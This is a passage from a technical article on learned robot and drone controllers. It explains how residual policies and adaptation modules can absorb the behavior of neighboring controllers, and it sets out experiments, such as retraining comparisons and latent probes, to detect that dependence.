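3. Switch off or retune one neighbor and train five more times. Keep the nominal controller, the reward and the number of steps the same.
4. Collect states that occurred in both sets of runs, including some with large deviations.
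5. Give every state to all ten networks, average the outputs within each set, and subtract one average from the other.
6. Restore the neighbor and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next one on the list.

For each state, the result is

D(s) = average of f(s) with the neighbor − average of f(s) without it.

The plant, the nominal controller and the reward are the same in both sets, so any difference beyond chance is the part of the correction due to that neighbor. In the earlier numerical example, the correction would be +0.6x with the neighbor and zero without it, so D would cancel the neighbor's −0.6x. With the objective that penalizes effort, D would be only about +0.42x. So D measures how the correction responded to the neighbor under one reward, which can differ from what the neighbor does. After a retuning, D measures only the effect of the change in settings.

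For the comparison to be valid, the new runs must start with an empty replay buffer, because the next states in the old data already reflect the neighbor's actions. They should also start with a new critic and the correction at zero. Continuing from the existing correction would save time, but any part of it that training had not yet undone would make D too small. If the network also takes the nominal command as input, as in the object-centric study, both sets must receive the same command for the same state.

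The choice of states matters because switching off a neighbor changes which states the plant reaches. A network's output is unreliable in states that were absent from its training, so the comparison should use only states that occur in both sets of runs. Ordinary operation produces mostly small deviations, so the engineer may have to start some training runs far from the target.

### Separating chance from dependence

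Two training runs with identical settings produce different networks because the initial weights, the exploration noise and the order in which the algorithm samples its stored data all vary. The networks' outputs may differ widely even if they perform equally well, because a robot can often push a block to its target along several paths. A penalty on the size of the correction, like the one Schaff and Walter use, should reduce these differences by favoring the smallest correction that works.

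A single pair of networks isn't enough. To illustrate, here are invented corrections from ten runs for a large deviation of 10 and a small one of 1.

| State | Five runs with the neighbor | Average | Five runs without it | Average | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 10 | 6.6, 4.9, 5.9, 7.0, 5.6 | 6.0 | −0.3, 0.9, −1.2, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| x = 1 | 1.2, −0.5, 0.5, 1.6, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9, −0.3, 0.0, −1.2, 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

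At x = 10, any pair of networks shows the dependence, with differences between 4.0 and 8.2. At x = 1, a single pair could give a difference anywhere from −1.4 to 2.8, although the true difference is the same share of x. The standard error of D, the typical chance error in an average over five runs, is about 0.5 in both rows. The difference is more than ten times the standard error at x = 10 but barely larger than it at x = 1.

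The engineer adds up the squared differences over all the chosen states and tests whether this single total could be due to chance, because testing thousands of states one by one would produce many false alarms. Ten networks can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the engineer calculates the total for each split. If the neighbor had no influence, every split would be equally likely to give the largest total, so the true split would do so by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

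With three runs per set, there are only ten ways to split the networks, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten. Three runs are common in this field, for example in the object-centric study's simulations, but it takes at least four per set to bring that chance below 5 percent. Adding more states or longer test runs can't replace more training runs, because it only measures the same few networks more precisely.

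### Costs and failures

Checking n neighbors with five runs per setting takes 5(n + 1) training runs, or 25 for four neighbors. Johannink and colleagues needed three hours of training on a real robot, so 25 runs of that length would take 75 hours, not counting the time to switch settings. In simulation, the length of a run depends on the task. Silver and colleagues needed about a million steps for pick-and-place, whereas Schaff and Walter trained each correction for 100 million steps, and 25 such runs would take 2.5 billion. An engineer who cannot do every run could start with the neighbors that people are most likely to change.

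Changing one neighbor at a time can miss a dependence on two that back each other up. Suppose two protective controllers act at the same limit, and either can hold the deviation there alone. Switching off either one leaves the training data unchanged, so D is zero for both. The correction's reliance on them would show up only with both switched off. Testing all pairs among four neighbors adds six settings, or 30 runs, so it makes sense to test only pairs that do similar jobs.

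A result of zero can also mean that the training failed. All corrections start at zero, so ten undertrained networks would look much alike whatever the neighbor did. Each set should first show that its corrections improve on the nominal controller wherever there is room for improvement. An engineer can also add a known error, such as the constant one Johannink and colleagues used, to the commands in one set of runs and check that the subtraction recovers roughly the same amount with the opposite sign. If it doesn't, a zero for a real neighbor is little evidence that the corrections don't depend on it.

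The neighbor may also be impossible to simulate, for instance because its manufacturer keeps the program secret. If the log contains the neighbor's measurements and commands, an engineer can train a model to imitate the neighbor, as Schaff and Walter did with human players. Cruder substitutes can fail. The laggy and noisy pilots were meant to imitate human weaknesses, but with corrections trained on them, the imitation pilot still crashed in 48 and 99 percent of landings, respectively.

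If a simulator was fitted to operating data recorded while the neighbor was running, its physics may already include the neighbor's behavior. Switching off a separate neighbor module then leaves that absorbed behavior in place, and leaving the module on counts the neighbor twice. Subtracting one result from the other would still give a clear and repeatable difference, but for a plant that doesn't match the real one. Before relying on that difference, the engineer needs to know that the simulator's physics came from design data, or from a test with the neighbor off or disturbed independently.

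Without an adequate simulator, the remaining option is to train on the real system with the neighboring controller retuned. Switching that controller off would give a larger difference, but may be too dangerous. A small retuning gives a smaller difference, which takes more training runs to distinguish from chance, and each run explores by sending noisy commands to a plant that may be less protected than usual.

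## Checking an online adaptation module for dependence on neighbors

An engineer can run one trained adaptation module next to different neighbors and compare the latents it produces, because the weights stay the same and only the latent changes. She can't compare two separately trained modules by subtracting their outputs, as she can with residual policies, because the entries of a latent have no units and two training runs can spread the same information over them differently. How to interpret a difference between latents depends on how the module learned to produce them.

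### How rapid motor adaptation works

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation for a 12 kg four-legged robot. Training took place entirely in simulation. The simulator varied the physical conditions and recorded them as 17 numbers: three for the mass and position of the load, twelve for motor strength, one for ground friction and one for terrain height under the feet.

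In the first training phase, an encoder network μ compresses this list, e, into a latent z of 8 numbers, and the base policy π uses the latent to choose the next action:

z = μ(e), a = π(x, a_prev, z).

Here x holds 30 measurements of joint positions, joint speeds, body tilt and foot contact, and a_prev is the previous action, which is a target angle for each of the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the latent keeps the information in the 17 numbers that helps the robot walk. This phase took about 1.2 billion simulated steps, or roughly a day on a desktop computer.

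A real robot has no such list, so the second phase trains another network, the adaptation module φ, to estimate the latent from the last 50 states and actions, which cover 0.5 seconds. This can work because a leg never moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load and the ground. The simulator can compute the true latent, so the module learns by minimizing the squared error of its estimate. During this training, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the training data include many stumbles.

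On the robot, the module updates the latent 10 times a second, and the base policy runs 100 times a second using the most recent one. Neither network's weights change. In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5 percent of trials with the module, compared with 76.2 percent when the policy received the true latent and 52.1 percent when it ran without the module. A version that estimated the 17 numbers instead of the latent succeeded in 56.5 percent.

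Kumar and colleagues also threw a 5 kg sandbag onto the robot's back as it walked. The second and seventh entries of the latent jumped and stayed at their new values, while the rhythm of the gait recovered. On an oily sheet, the first and fifth entries moved. This is not enough evidence to label the second and seventh entries "payload", because the plots show two of the eight entries in a single run, and the researchers did not test whether other causes move the same entries.

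### A push that looks like a load

Kumar and colleagues explain why so little data can be enough. Some physical parameters affect the measurements identically, so the module doesn't have to tell them apart. The latent doesn't have to be correct in a "ground truth" sense, they write: "What matters is that it leads to the 'right' action." *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes the latent as a proxy for system identification, which the module learns from correlations rather than a causal model of the robot.

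This reasoning is sound as long as everything that acts on the robot resembles something on the list, but no entry represents another controller. Suppose someone mounts an arm with its own controller on the robot's back, and the arm presses down with 49 newtons. At rest, the legs respond as they would to a 5 kg load, so the module will probably output the latent for a load. If a neighbor resists the robot's movements, the module may output the latent for different friction. This is an inference from how the module learns, which Kumar and colleagues did not test.

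Their training did include one neighbor, however, a simple controller below the base policy that uses two gains to turn the target angles into motor torques. Kumar and colleagues varied both gains slightly in the simulator but left them off the list. If motor strength multiplies the torque, raising both gains by 10 percent has the same effect as making all 12 motors 10 percent stronger, so the module can only output the latent for stronger motors. The mistake does no harm here, because both changes call for the same adjustment.

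The arm on the robot's back differs because a load and a push are no longer equivalent once the robot accelerates. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the force of a payload as its mass times the difference between gravity and the payload's acceleration. When the robot accelerates upward at 2 m/s², a 5 kg load presses down with 59 newtons, up from 49 at rest, while a neighbor's constant push of 49 newtons does not change.

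Wang and colleagues trained a network that estimates the outside force on a four-legged robot from 0.18 seconds of measurements. In simulation, its typical error was between 1.4 and 2.8 newtons. They state that the estimator does not identify whether a force comes from a payload or a person, that contact, terrain and the motors can confound it, and that its answer may not be unique. In separate trials, the robot used the same estimate to carry loads and to follow a leash. In leash mode, a horizontal force above 10 newtons makes the robot walk in that direction. If the robot carried the 8.5 kg test load in this mode and tilted forward by 7 degrees, the load would contribute 10.2 newtons along its body, enough to start it walking with nobody pulling the leash.

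When an adaptation module mistakes a neighbor's behavior for a physical change, the harm depends on whether correcting for that change is roughly the right response. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) tests a calibration method for robot arms that estimates effects such as a changed gain or a delay separately for each axis of movement. One test subtracted 0.15 from the size of every arm command, and the method estimated this as a gain of about 0.7. That is exact for a command of 0.5, which becomes 0.35, but a command of 1 becomes 0.85. The estimate still improved performance. When the tests rotated sideways and forward commands into each other by 30 degrees, the method's closest estimate made performance worse, because adjusting each axis separately cannot undo a rotation. By analogy, misreading a neighbor that merely weakens the robot's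 movements may be fairly harmless, while misreading one that responds to a sideways movement with a forward push could be much worse.

Some systems do tell the causes apart. The framework in *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) distinguishes the weight of an unknown object from a person's push while a robot arm is moving, so the arm can support the object and still yield to the person. *TAM* (2026) explains that an arm's estimate of outside torque, computed from measured joint torques, can reveal a wrong payload but may stay near zero when the problem is joint friction. That estimate would help separate loads from worn joints, but not from a neighbor pushing on the arm, since loads and pushes both produce outside torques.

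### What later versions changed

Several later designs address the gap between the true latent and the module's estimate. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a two-legged robot, with 147 physical factors, an 8-number latent and about 2 seconds of history. The module's error stayed too high, and they suggest that the measurements may not fully reveal the latent. They added a third phase, in which they froze the module and continued training the base policy on the imperfect estimates. *Deep Whole-Body Control* (2022) trains the encoder, the module and the policy together in one stage. *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026) first trains the module to reproduce both the latent and the actions of the original policy, then trains the module and policy together, because small errors in the latent had upset the robot's balance.

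These changes let neighbors affect the base policy as well as the module. If a neighbor runs in the simulator during the extra training, the base policy learns what to do for each estimated latent with that neighbor present, and its weights absorb the neighbor's behavior much as a residual policy's would. The module then responds only to departures from this baseline. An engineer can check for this dependence as she would in a residual policy, by retraining the base policy with the neighbor changed and comparing the actions.

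Other designs have no separate adaptation module. *DexFormer* (2026) controls robot hands with a single policy that reads the recent history directly, so a check has to examine the policy's internal activations. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) optimizes one latent that all simulated environments share. While that latent stays constant, the policy can't use it to track changes in a neighboring controller.

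Some methods don't use physical parameters to define the latent. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* that payload and friction both appear as "resistance to acceleration", and that rapid motor adaptation may still give two such cases very different latents because their parameters differ. Their encoder learns to predict movements and to give similar movements similar latents, so a neighbor's effect should get a latent close to that of a physical change that moves the robot in a similar way. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) train their encoder only to predict the next state. They study abrupt changes, such as commands that suddenly have the opposite effect, and warn that a small error in the latent can select the wrong response. Replacing a neighbor with another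 make could be such a change, whereas a small retuning probably isn't.

### Decoding a latent into physical models

A heavy drone can fly like a lighter one with weaker motors, so Zhang and colleagues decode each latent into a range of drones that could have produced it, rather than a single set of physical parameters. Their flight policy uses an 8-number latent, and each drone has 19 parameters, including its mass, arm length, drag, motor effectiveness and outside torques. They recorded 20,000 pairs of parameters and latents in simulation and trained a decoder on them. The decoder starts from random numbers and adjusts them in 50 small steps, guided by the latent, until they form a plausible set of drone parameters. Starting from different random numbers gives another plausible set.

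To test the decoder, Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded flights of a real 925-gram drone. The drone flew figure eights at three speeds, and in a fourth test it hovered while someone attached a 100-gram weight off-center. Each decoded drone defines a conventional controller, and they compared its motor commands with the learned policy's in the same situations. They did the same with a second decoder, trained to give one best answer per latent. The table gives errors on a scale where full motor speed is 1.

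| Flight | Error, range of drones | Correlation, range of drones | Error, single best answer | Correlation, single best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure eight in 5 s | 0.032 | 0.723 | 0.059 | 0.077 |
| Figure eight in 10 s | 0.034 | 0.710 | 0.064 | 0.145 |
| Figure eight in 15 s | 0.032 | 0.775 | 0.073 | 0.172 |
| Added weight | 0.031 | 0.812 | 0.064 | 0.614 |

The single answer does badly because it averages over many possible drones, and the average may not be a drone that would fly that way. The results suggest that a latent represents a group of systems that need similar control. They show that the decoded drones need nearly the same commands, but not that the real drone is one of them.

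When Zhang and colleagues simulated outside forces, the decoded drones predicted sideways errors at the right scale but spread the vertical errors too widely. This matters because another drone hovering overhead pushes mainly downward. The 19 parameters include outside torques but no outside force, so the decoder would have to represent that push as, for example, a larger mass or weaker motors. An engineer could add the neighbor's settings to the parameters and retrain the decoder on simulated flights with the neighbor present. If the decoded settings then scatter over their whole range, the latent carries little information about the neighbor.

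### Agents that encode a partner

The strongest evidence that a network can learn a neighbor's properties without being instructed to comes from a cooking game. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to prepare and serve soup with a partner program. The agent's network is recurrent, so it carries memory from one step to the next. Partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. Training rewarded delivered soups and, early on, steps toward them such as putting onions in the pot.

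Afterward, Mon-Williams and colleagues fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums, to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The agent had not been explicitly trained to represent these speeds. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent worked with the partner.

In another experiment, the agent could perceive only its own position, its orientation and what it was holding. Its partners prepared ingredients with varying amounts of random behavior. Agents trained with many partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. These agents are the closest parallel to an adaptation module, which also cannot observe its neighbors directly. The scores show that memory and varied partners help,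 but they are less direct evidence of what the memory contains than a probe would be.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs. The agent's memory moved from the region typical of the first kind of partner to the region typical of the second.

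### The case for adaptation as a remedy

On this evidence, adaptation looks like a remedy for changing neighbors and not just another way to depend on them. In the linear plant from earlier, the nominal controller and correction together command −0.1x, because the neighbor supplies −0.6x. If the neighbor stops when the deviation is 10, the fixed correction lets the deviation grow to 11, 12.1 and 13.3. An adapting correction measures the effect of its first command and estimates that the effective plant factor has risen from 0.6 to 1.2, without identifying the neighbor as the cause. It then raises the total gain to 0.7, and the deviation goes to 11, 5.5 and 2.75.

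Misreading a neighbor also does not necessarily do damage, as the motor gains of the walking robot showed. Adaptation may work even for changes that never occurred within a training episode. In *Ctrl-F* (2026), a policy for a humanoid robot moves objects without receiving their mass. A version trained with a constant mass within each episode adjusted its force to a mid-episode change just as well as a version trained with changing masses. However, both versions can observe the object and correct the force when it starts to drift. A module that has only its own robot's measurements has less information for making such corrections.

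The soup experiments don't give the same reassurance about partner changes that an agent hasn't trained for. The agent that recovered from a new partner had trained in episodes where the partner had a 50 percent chance of changing. Kumar and colleagues also redrew the physical conditions during training, on average every 250 steps, or 2.5 seconds. Neither result shows how a module responds when its neighbor changes in operation but never changed during training. Mon-Williams and colleagues also kept the best of five trained agents for each kitchen layout, so their results show what is possible more than what an ordinary training run will produce.

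The probes also recovered much less about the partner when the agent could not decide its partner's job, even less than from an agent trained with only one partner. Most corrections can't command their neighbors, but they can influence a neighbor indirectly by moving a quantity that it measures. Whether this is enough influence for a network to learn the neighbor's properties is an open question. A faster agent tended to learn a way of working that ignored its partner, so a strong correction might gain little from encoding a weak neighbor.

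Adapting to a neighbor also causes errors when the neighbor returns to its old behavior. *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Stein Brito and McNamee, 2025) adds a correction that updates its weights during operation so that the robot moves as a learned model predicts. In simulation, the correction brought a point mass back on course after a disturbance to its commands. Removing the disturbance made the mass veer off in the opposite direction until the correction had readjusted. A neighbor that switches on and off will cause such an error at each change, and one that switches faster than the correction adapts could keep it permanently wrong. A module with frozen weights should recover sooner because its history is only half a second long, but during that half second it mixes measurements from before and after the change.

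### Two controllers that both adapt

The partners in the cooking game differ from each other, but none of them learns during an episode. In a plant, the neighbor may adapt as well. Suppose two controllers act on

x′ = 1.2x + u1 + u2,

with u1 = −k1·x and u2 = −k2·x, and each adjusts its own gain to make the closed-loop factor 0.5. Controller 1 knows u1 and measures x and x′, so it can calculate the effective plant factor (x′ − u1)/x = 1.2 − k2. It then sets its gain to this number minus 0.5. Controller 2 does the same, which gives

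k1 ← 0.7 − k2 and k2 ← 0.7 − k1.

Both are satisfied whenever k1 + k2 = 0.7, so the gains could be 0.35 and 0.35, 0.7 and 0, or 2 and −1.3. If the controllers take turns updating, they reach gains with this sum after one update and stay there. If they update simultaneously, each corrects the whole error on its own.

| Update | k1 | k2 | Sum | Closed-loop factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
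| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The sum alternates between 0.9 and 0.5 for as long as both controllers keep updating. Each controller works as designed, but neither ever reaches its target of 0.5. An operator might not notice, because deviations still die out.

A third controller with the same rule makes the problem much worse. The sum goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 1.5 and then −0.9, where the closed-loop factor is 2.1. With N controllers that each move a fraction η of the way toward their target, every update multiplies the error in the sum by 1 − Nη. Half steps (η = 0.5) settle two controllers in one update and still work for three, but the error alternates without shrinking for four and grows for five. A rule that worked in a test with one neighbor could therefore fail after more are installed.

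The split between the gains can drift even when their sum is steady. Suppose two controllers take half steps, both gains start at 0.35, and noise in the controllers' separate sensors shifts each one's target by a typical 0.02 per update. The controllers correct errors in the sum, so it stays within about 0.014 of 0.7. Nothing corrects the difference between the gains, so it tends to grow. After 10,000 updates, about 17 minutes at 10 updates a second, a typical difference is 1.4. One gain may then be 1.06 and the other −0.36, so the second controller increases the deviation while the first counteracts both the second controller and the plant. The closed-loop factor is still about 0.5, so the drift doesn't show in the measured x.

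Switching off the first controller reveals the dependence. The second starts with the wrong sign, and if it keeps taking a half step at each time step, a deviation of 10 grows to about 16 before it shrinks. With an even split between the controllers, the deviation would have fallen to 8.5 and then 5.7.

This result is calculated from a simple model. Two learned modules would respond to each other less regularly, and a penalty on effort during training may favor an even split. If both controllers used the same sensor and made the same errors, the difference would not drift. But two robots carrying a table together are in much the same position as the controllers in the model, since each can feel only the part of the load that the other isn't lifting. Mon-Williams and colleagues used partners with fixed abilities, so their work provides no evidence on how such a pair would behave.

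### Probing the latent and switching the neighbor

The check below is a proposal that combines the probes of Mon-Williams and colleagues with replacing the neighboring controller while keeping the plant the same. It is easiest to run in a simulator that includes the neighbor as a separate program.

1. Fix the payload, friction and every other physical condition. Run the correction with the neighbor at several settings, including off, and record the latent, the measurements and the actions.
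2. Fit a linear probe that predicts the neighbor's setting from the latent. Mon-Williams and colleagues made 20 runs per partner and used 16 for fitting and 4 for testing. Keeping whole runs apart is essential, because neighboring time steps of one run have almost the same latent. A probe fitted to random numbers shows what chance alone achieves.
3. Hold the neighbor at its normal setting, vary the physical conditions one at a time and fit a probe for each, for example one for payload in kilograms.
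4. Apply the probes from step 3 to the runs from step 1, in which only the neighbor changed.
5. Switch the neighbor in the middle of a run, then switch it back. Record how far the deviation grows and how long the latent takes to settle each time.

Step 4 measures the module's misreading in physical units. Suppose the payload never changes, but the payload probe goes from 0 to 1.8 kg when the neighbor switches off. The module then encodes the missing neighbor as a 1.8 kg load, at least along the latent's payload direction. The engineer can then check whether the right response to a 1.8 kg load is also safe when the neighbor is off. If the neighbor's effect falls outside the range the probes were fitted on, the reading in kilograms means little, and the base policy may also be working outside its training range.

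A probe that finds the neighbor's setting does not prove that the base policy uses it. To find out, the engineer can give the policy the same state twice, once with a latent recorded beside the normal neighbor and once with a latent recorded beside the changed one, and subtract the two actions:

D(s) = π(s, z_changed) − π(s, z_normal).

Unlike the latent, the action has units. If D is near zero in all the states that matter, the policy isn't responding to what the module detected. A large D means the policy is compensating, and the run from step 5 shows whether it does so in the right direction. The latents should come from similar moments, such as the same point in a robot's stride, because a latent also varies a little with the movement.

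A null probe result is harder to interpret. The module may not encode the neighbor, a linear probe may be too simple to find it, or the plant may have moved too little for the neighbor's setting to affect the record. Repeating the runs with larger disturbances distinguishes the last possibility from the first two. It also helps to change a payload by a known amount and confirm that the payload probe responds.

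Physical conditions on a real plant can't be held exactly constant, but switching the neighbor back to its original behavior helps separate its effect from other changes. If, over several switches, the latent moves when the neighbor changes and returns when the neighbor does, wear or weather is an unlikely cause. If the neighbor also adapts, the engineer should first freeze the neighbor's gain, or the run will measure the combined response of both controllers. A second, longer run with both adapting can then show whether the split between them drifts, if the log includes both the neighbor's commands and the correction's.

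## Giving the correction information about the neighbor

An adaptation module has to infer a neighbor's effect from the plant's movements. A designer can instead give the correction an extra input w that describes the neighbor. The learning algorithm then fits a separate transition law for each value of w,

P_eff(s′ | s, a, w) = Σ_v π_N(v | s, w) · P(s′ | s, a, v, w),

and no longer averages over everything the neighbor did. The input w appears in both factors because it may describe the neighbor's rule or, as with a drone's position, the physics.

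In the linear example, the plant and nominal controller together have a factor of 0.5, which the neighbor's gain g changes to 0.5 − g. If w is g, the correction g·x restores the designed factor of 0.5 for every g. If w is the neighbor's current command v, the correction −v restores it whatever rule produces v, even if somebody later installs a different controller.

The extra input doesn't remove the dependence by itself. If the neighbor applied v = −0.6x throughout training, the corrections −v and +0.6x give identical outputs on every training step, so the algorithm can't distinguish them, even though only −v will still cancel the neighbor's action if its behavior changes. The neighbor's behavior has to vary during training for the network to learn to use the input correctly.

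### The neighbor's position and velocity

Drones that fly in formation are a well-studied case. Neural-Swarm, the 2020 method of Shi and colleagues, predicts the vertical force that nearby drones exert on a drone, and the drone's conventional controller adjusts its thrust to cancel it. The network learns a force, so it needs flight records but no trial and error. The researchers first measured the rotors' thrust on a load cell at different battery voltages. They then calculated the interaction force from each moment of flight as

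f_a = m·v̇ − m·g − R·f_u,

where m is the drone's mass, v̇ its measured acceleration, g gravity and R·f_u the thrust in the direction the drone is pointing. Whatever gravity and thrust don't explain counts as the neighbors' effect.

The network has the form ρ(Σ_j φ(x_j)), where x_j is six numbers, the relative position and velocity of neighbor j. One small network, φ, turns each neighbor's six numbers into a list of 40. The program adds up these lists, and another small network, ρ, turns the total into a force. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the neighbors, so swapping two identical drones can't change the prediction. The total has 40 entries however many drones are nearby, so the network can run with more neighbors than it had in training. Because ρ comes after the sum, the force predicted for several neighbors together can differ from the sum of the forces predicted for each one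 alone.

Shi and colleagues also limit the network's slope. After each training step they rescale its weights so that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple, a technique called spectral normalization. This supports a stability result in which the position error shrinks exponentially to at most

d / (λ_min(Λ)² · λ_min(K)),

where Λ and K are matrices of controller gains, λ_min is a matrix's smallest eigenvalue, and d is the fastest rate at which the prediction error can change. A constant prediction error does no lasting harm, because the controller also reacts to the accumulated position error. The slope limit keeps the prediction from jumping, but the bound d itself is an assumption, and a neighbor unlike those in the training data could break it.

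In the flight test, drones at different heights swapped sides so that all of them briefly lined up vertically, 20 to 25 cm apart. The table gives the largest height error of any drone over six repetitions, in centimeters.

| Force prediction | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 13.9 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| Trained with 2 drones | 2.7 | 15.0 | 29.4 | no result |
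| Trained with up to 3 | 2.6 | 8.2 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| Trained with up to 4 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

The network trained with two drones made flights with three or four drones worse than flights with no prediction. Its inputs were accurate, but its training data included no overlapping airflows. In the larger teams, some errors remained even where the prediction was good, because the motors had reached their maximum thrust.

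*Neural-Swarm2* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to two sizes of drone, with a separate φ for small drones, large drones and the ground. When a large drone flew over a small one, the median of the worst height errors fell from 17 to 7 cm. In a team of 16, where a drone could have 15 neighbors instead of the two in training, the predictions were less accurate but still reduced the largest error from 15 to 10 cm. Leaving out relative velocity raised the prediction error by 18 percent. A drone that estimated the force live from recent measurements, without a trained network, quickly crashed because the estimates were late and noisy.

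Shi and colleagues point out that the force they learn doesn't depend on the controller that flew the drones during data collection. A new control program may send the upper drone on a different path, but the force at each relative position and velocity should stay about the same. A correction that takes position and velocity as inputs can therefore account for a new control law to the extent that the law affects the force through those inputs.

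Inputs that describe only a neighbor's position and motion miss changes that act through something else, such as thrust. The simulator in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the speed of the air under a drone as proportional to the square root of its thrust. A drone that picks up a load of half its own weight hovers with 50 percent more thrust, so the air moves about 22 percent faster. If drag grows with the square of airspeed, a rough estimate is that the push on a drone below grows by half, while the network's inputs stay the same.

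The neighbor's position also doesn't show what the neighbor will do next, which matters more for a residual policy trained by reinforcement learning than for a force prediction. Like Schaff and Walter's corrections, such a policy would learn which moves the neighbor usually makes next.

More recent work on formations still relies on positions. In *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight*, Hsieh, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the learned force depend only on the drones' positions and velocities, because including thrust would make the motor commands much harder to calculate. Their network adds a correction to a physics model and uses only the vertical and horizontal distances between two drones. With less than 30 seconds of training data, it cut the average tracking error by 31 percent compared with controllers that ignore the interaction. The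 model assumes that the upper drone is nearly hovering, so it would not cover a new controller that makes that drone tilt sharply.

*Online Adaptation for Flying Quadrotors in Tight Formations* (2025) adds up the forces from neighbors within a set range, but Shi and colleagues found that the combined force on a 34-gram drone could differ from such a sum by 11.4 grams. The 2025 paper pairs this model with online adaptation, which might also absorb a change in thrust. Hsieh and colleagues name the same combination as future work.

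### The neighbor's type

Knowing a neighbor's position helps little when two neighbors in the same place behave differently. *PeRP* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives a correction information about how a driver responds to advice. In its simulation, 40 cars circle a 640-meter single-lane ring, on which stop-and-go waves form. One driver receives a recommended speed from a base policy, which holds each recommendation for 1 to 10 seconds. The driver is a neighbor below the correction, because every recommendation affects the car only through the driver. The simulated drivers come in five types, which on average drive 5 or 2.5 m/s slower than advised, at the advised speed, or 2.5 or 5 m/s faster.

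A network compresses the last two seconds of speeds and distances into two numbers. These numbers formed a recognizable cluster for each type, even though the training data had no type labels. The correction takes the two numbers and the base policy's recommendation as input, and can change the recommendation by up to 6 m/s. The table shows the average speed of all the cars in m/s. A fixed speed limit gave 6.76.

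| Advice | Held for 2 s | Held for 5 s | Held for 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 8.21 | 7.53 | 6.45 |
| Correction without driver information | 8.22 | 7.64 | 6.58 |
| Correction with the true type | 8.22 | 7.82 | 6.47 |
| Correction with the inferred type | 8.24 | 7.85 | 6.70 |

Hasan and colleagues report a 22 percent improvement over the speed limit, but the base policy alone accounts for 21 points of it. Giving the correction an inferred driver type added 0.2 percent at two seconds and 2.7 percent at five, compared with a correction that had no driver information. The correction that received the true type did slightly worse than the one that had to infer it, although a true label should be at least as useful. They suspect that differences in exploration during training caused this, and such differences could also explain much of the gain from the inferred type. They evaluated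 the best model of each kind, left out runs with collisions, and used no human drivers.

They motivate their design by saying that residual policies don't adjust to controllers that differ slightly from the one used in training. Schaff and Walter's crossed-pilot experiment agrees with this, but the traffic simulation doesn't test it. The correction without driver information presumably trained with the same mix of drivers, which would explain why it lost so little performance. Training it with one type of driver and running it with another would test the claim directly.

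The type input can represent a switch between the five simulated types, but each driver kept the same type for a whole run, so we don't know how the correction handles a change partway through. Even with perfect inference, a driver who goes 8 m/s slower than advised would still be 2 m/s too slow after the largest possible correction. The simulation also assumes perfect reaction times, so the two numbers may place drivers who react late near a familiar type that needs a different response. With an explicit list of types, such as the makes and software versions of a neighboring controller, failures are easier to notice because a new version has no entry.

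### The neighbor's strategy, inferred from its actions

If the neighbor's actions are observable, the correction can keep checking which known strategy fits them best. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, a method of this kind, in a harder version of the cooking game described earlier. TALENTS is a complete agent rather than a correction to a nominal controller, so using it next to industrial controllers is an extrapolation. Unlike the recurrent agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues, it keeps an explicit estimate of its partner's strategy that an engineer can read.

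1. Researchers record 500 to 700 games between agents trained for the purpose. A network learns to compress 50 steps of a player's behavior into 8 numbers that help predict the next 50 actions.
2. A clustering algorithm divides these 8-number codes into strategies. For one kitchen it found 11.
3. The cooperating agent trains with simulated partners generated from each strategy. For every strategy, it learns which of its own 27 actions to favor or avoid.
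4. During a game, each strategy predicts the partner's next action. The algorithm then raises the weight of strategies that predicted well, and the agent plays its response to the strategy with the highest weight.

The weight w_c of strategy c changes in two stages. The algorithm multiplies it by p_c^η, where p_c is the probability that the strategy gave to the partner's actual action and η is 0.2, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then computes

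w_c ← (1 − α)·w_c + α/K,

where K is the number of strategies and α = 0.4. This step, called fixed share, keeps some weight on every strategy.

Suppose there are two strategies, and every action is 2.7 times as likely under the partner's true strategy as under the other. If a partner is replaced after 100 actions by one who uses the other strategy, it takes another 100 actions to offset the earlier evidence without the sharing step. With the sharing step, the estimate switches after two actions, but two untypical actions by the same partner can also change it.

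The tests paired TALENTS with 12 unfamiliar programs in four kitchens. In the open kitchen, it scored 842, compared with 574 for an agent trained with generated partners but no estimate of their strategy, and 470 for one trained directly with a set of partner programs. In a kitchen that gives each player fixed duties, the agent trained directly with partner programs did best, scoring 79 to TALENTS's 57. The paper suggests that the generated partners were often too unskilled in that kitchen to produce much reward.

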